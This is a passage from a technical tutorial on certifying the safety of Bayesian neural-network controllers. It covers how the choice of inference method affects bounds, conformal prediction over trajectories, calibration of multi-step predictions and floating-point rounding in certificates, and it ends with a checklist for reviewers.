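For the learned policy, the average bound is almost twice as high under variational inference, and the epistemic uncertainty is 5 to 10 times lower. The paper measures this uncertainty as a variance, so the predictions spread over a range two to three times narrower.

A narrow posterior raises the bound whether or not the posterior is accurate. Suppose the average prediction puts the puck 0.05 from the edge of an obstacle, and the predictions of different networks have a standard deviation of 0.03. Then 95.2% of the networks keep the puck clear. If the inference method understates the standard deviation as 0.01, practically all of them do. If the weights are redrawn at each of ten such steps, the probability of staying clear throughout is 0.61 with the wider posterior and almost exactly 1 with the narrower one. Both posteriors come from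 the same data, and the real puck is equally safe in both cases.

Wicker and colleagues attribute variational inference's higher bound to its tendency to understate uncertainty. If they are right, the bound of 0.399 is the less trustworthy one, because it leaves out networks that the data haven't ruled out.

A higher bound can also mean that the model has improved. In another experiment, Wicker and colleagues trained the variational model for between 10 and 1,500 passes through the data. After 10 passes, its predictions were far from the true ten-step trajectory, and longer training improved both the predictions and the certified bounds. Comparing a model's predictions with new data shows whether it has become more accurate or just more confident, which the bound alone can't show. If the predicted spread is three times too narrow, an interval that should contain 90% of outcomes contains only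 about 42%, which would be obvious after a few dozen observations.

The comparison in the table has some weaknesses. The paper labels SWAG as variational inference, but SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary training passes through and doesn't use a prior. The learned policies may also differ, since training updates each policy together with its model. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. For this course, the sampler discarded its first 25 samples and kept the next 500, which is a short run for 554 weights. A reviewer should ask for several runs from different starting weights and check that they lead to similar bounds.

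In a Bayesian policy, the posterior is part of the controller, so the choice of inference method affects how the system behaves. In the driving test, more cars crossed the boundary with the wide posterior from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than with the narrower one from variational inference. The posterior to certify is therefore the one the software uses.

### When the posterior is a few hundred samples

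Extending a certificate from 500 sampled networks to the posterior they came from requires another statistical step. Suppose all 500 pass every test along a 50-step route, so that the bound is 1 apart from noise. If the networks are independent draws, we can be 95% confident that at least $0.05^{1/500} \approx 99.4\%$ of the posterior passes every test. The guarantee for the full posterior is therefore 0.994 if the weights stay fixed and $0.994^{50} \approx 0.74$ if they are redrawn at each step.

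Successive samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are usually correlated, so 500 of them carry less information than 500 independent draws. If they carry only as much information as 50 independent draws, the 99.4% falls to 94.2%, and the guarantee for redrawn weights over 50 steps falls to 0.05.

This calculation also requires the engineer to choose the policy and the cells before looking at the samples. A synthesized policy violates this condition if its actions were chosen using the same samples, because it may suit those networks better than the rest of the posterior. The engineer can fix this by drawing a fresh set of networks for the final certification, just as one tests a classifier on new data.

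### How model error reduces a bound

A bound under the model gives no information about model error. If the engineer can limit this error, however, part of the bound carries over to the real system. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probability that the model gives to a set of next states and the real probability, over all states, actions and sets. We can then run the model and the real system side by side, with their random draws paired so that they land in the same state as often as possible. At each step they separate with probability at most $\delta$. If the bound under the model is $p$, the real probability of success is therefore at least

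$$p - N\delta.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and 50 steps, an error of 0.001 leaves 0.85, and an error of 0.01 leaves 0.40.

The formula is useless for the puck, because the real puck has no noise. Its next state is a single point, and the model's Gaussian noise gives that point probability zero, so $\delta = 1$ even if the average prediction is perfect. Here it is better to bound the distance between the predicted and real next states and enlarge the landing sets by that distance.

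Jackson and colleagues obtain such a distance for a Gaussian process, with a theorem that requires a known bound on the complexity of the true dynamics. Methods of this kind also make assumptions about the noise. Zhang and Soudjani discuss two related Gaussian process methods, both of which assume that the noise is added to the next state. One requires the noise to have a maximum size, and the other requires large values to be about as rare as under a Gaussian distribution. If large values are more common in the real noise than the method allows, its theorem doesn't apply.

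Zhang and Soudjani avoid these assumptions by estimating the distribution of the next state directly from observed transitions. If $(X_i, Y_i)$ are the observed states and next states for a given action, their estimate is

$$\hat T(x' \mid x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x - X_i)\,K'(x' - Y_i)}{\sum_i K(x - X_i)}.$$

The functions $K$ and $K'$ are narrow Gaussian bumps. Transitions that started near $x$ get the most weight, and each adds a small bump around the state it led to. Bumps that are too wide blur the details of the dynamics, and bumps that are too narrow make the estimate depend on too few observations. The method also estimates the Lipschitz constant, which determines how small the cells have to be.

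The errors shrink in proportion to $n^{-1/(3+d)}$ for $n$ observations and $d$ state coordinates. This asymptotic rate describes how fast the errors fall as the data grow, but calculating the error for a particular dataset also requires the constant in front. If that constant were 1, the puck's 7,500 transitions would give an error of 0.28, and an error of 0.01 would take $10^{14}$ transitions. The convergence result is a reason to trust the method with enough data, but without the constant, a reviewer can't use it to subtract the error from a bound.

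### Conformal prediction over whole trajectories

Conformal prediction measures the model's errors on real runs and turns them into a guarantee for the next run. It doesn't require a correct posterior or a known noise distribution.

1. Fix the policy and a rule that predicts the whole trajectory from its starting state, for instance the average over the posterior.
2. Run the real system $m$ times, with starting states drawn in the same way as in later use.
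3. For each run, record the largest distance between the predicted and the real state at any step. This is the score of the run.
4. Sort the scores and let $q$ be the one at position $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest.

If the old runs and the new one are interchangeable, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the real state in the new run stays within $q$ of the prediction at every step. This is because the new score is equally likely to take any position in the ranking of all $m+1$ scores.

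For a 95% guarantee from 200 runs, $q$ is the 191st smallest score. If $q$ is 0.06 and, for every starting state, every trajectory that stays within 0.06 of the predicted one avoids the obstacle and ends in the goal, then the next run succeeds with probability at least 0.95. If this check fails for some starting states, the bound drops by the probability of starting in one of them.

Using only the largest error from each run keeps the number of runs low. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 runs, and a 99% guarantee at least 99. If the engineer instead bounded the error at each of 50 steps separately and added up the risks, each step would need a 99.9% guarantee to reach 95% overall, which requires at least 999 runs. Errors usually grow along a trajectory, so it helps to divide each error by a typical size for its step before taking the maximum. These typical sizes must be estimated from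 separate data.

The 95% is an average over all the sets of runs the engineer might have collected. With 200 runs, the true coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. With 19 runs, it is below 90% for about one set in seven. The guarantee is also an average over starting states, so a small group of them could fail every time.

Interchangeability is the main assumption, and a new policy breaks it because the system then visits different states and the model makes different errors. Worn tyres or a wet floor also break it. An engineer can't insert one-step errors measured on recorded data into the backward recursion, because those measurements give only an average over the recorded states and the recursion requires a bound for every cell.

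An engineer with hundreds of real runs could also count the successes. If 299 out of 299 runs succeed, this supports a success probability of at least 0.99 at 95% confidence, without any model. The conformal guarantee is more useful when the obstacles may move later, because the engineer can check the same tube around the predictions against a new layout, as long as the policy doesn't react to the change.

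### Calibrating predictions of many steps

A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 90% happen about 90% of the time. A model that is calibrated for one step may not be calibrated over many, because errors accumulate. *HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) addresses this by learning the errors of a trained model, an ordinary neural network that predicts the trajectory step by step. A second network receives the starting state, the current prediction and the time step, and looks up past errors from similar situations. The average of these errors corrects the prediction, and their spread gives an interval around it.

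They tested this on five simulated systems at three noise levels each, over 300 or 400 steps. For nine intervals, from 10% to 90%, they compared the stated percentage with the share of outcomes that fell inside the interval, then added up the squared differences to get a calibration error. The last column converts the average error into a typical gap per interval.

| Method | Average calibration error | Typical gap, percentage points |
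|---|---:|---:|
| HopCast | 0.046 | 7 |
| Trajectory sampling | 0.075 | 9 |
| Passing on only the mean | 0.21 | 15 |
| Moment matching | 0.68 | 27 |

The other three methods use an ensemble of networks. Trajectory sampling keeps each simulated copy of the system on one network, as TS∞ does, whereas moment matching draws new copies from a fitted Gaussian at every step. Moment matching gave intervals that were far too narrow. This is expected for systems that don't change over time, and it supports keeping the weights fixed when simulating them.

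However, trajectory sampling was better calibrated than HopCast at all three noise levels on the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a simple model of a nerve cell. At one of those levels, HopCast's typical gap was 19 percentage points. The published errors may also be too low. Shahid and Fleming describe shuffling the time steps of all the trajectories before splitting them into training and test data. If the evaluation used this split, the test states had close neighbours in the training set.

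The method works only for trajectories no longer than those in its training data, and only at the same time step. Shahid and Fleming also tune one setting by hand until the intervals look right. The larger problem for a certificate is that calibration is a measurement and gives no guarantee. Here it covers only one coordinate at one time step, and only intervals up to 90%. A claim that the puck succeeds with probability 0.99 depends on rare outcomes over the whole trajectory, and a model can pass all these tests and still get those outcomes badly wrong.

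The test is still useful for a Bayesian dynamics model because failing it is strong evidence against the posterior. The engineer would record real trajectories, simulate the model with fixed weights from the same starting states, and count how often the real state falls inside the intervals after 1, 10 and 50 steps.

### Rounding errors

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for inputs where rounding makes a certificate false. A formally verified program computed the certificates in exact arithmetic for three image classifiers that run with 32-bit numbers. He found false certificates for all three, but only for image changes between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$ in size. At the usual sizes, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search of the test images found none. With 16-bit numbers, false certificates appeared for changes between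 about 0.0004 and 0.009.

A malicious designer can make the problem much worse. In one classifier, Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but with 32-bit numbers, small values are lost to rounding when added to such large ones. Accuracy stayed at 98.3%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the network classifies differently.

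For a controlled system, the policy's rounding matters because the policy runs on the machine. The dynamics model doesn't, so its rounding matters only inside the verifier. The verifier should round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and widen the range of actions by the policy's largest rounding error. With 32-bit numbers and weights of ordinary size, these corrections are tiny next to the puck's cells, which are 0.02 wide. A policy compressed to 16 bits or fewer needs more care.

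### A checklist for the reviewer

Engineers call the physical system under control the plant. Before accepting a certificate, a reviewer should be able to do the following.

- Convert the horizon into seconds and compare it with how long the plant will run. Check what could happen between two time steps.
- Find out whether the proof keeps the weights fixed or redraws them. If the plant doesn't change over time, ask for a bound with fixed weights.
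- Read off the lowest bound in the region where the plant will start. Ignore averages over the whole state space.
- Identify the inference method, the number of samples and any truncation of the posterior. Ask for the bound under a second posterior, with networks that played no part in choosing the policy.
- Compare the noise in the model with measured noise, including its rare large values. Check that the code applies the loss from cutting off the tails.
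- Ask which number format the policy uses on the machine, and whether the verifier rounds outward.
- Count the runs of the real plant under exactly this policy, and how many failed. Compare the recorded trajectories with the model's intervals, and repeat the check whenever the policy or the plant changes.
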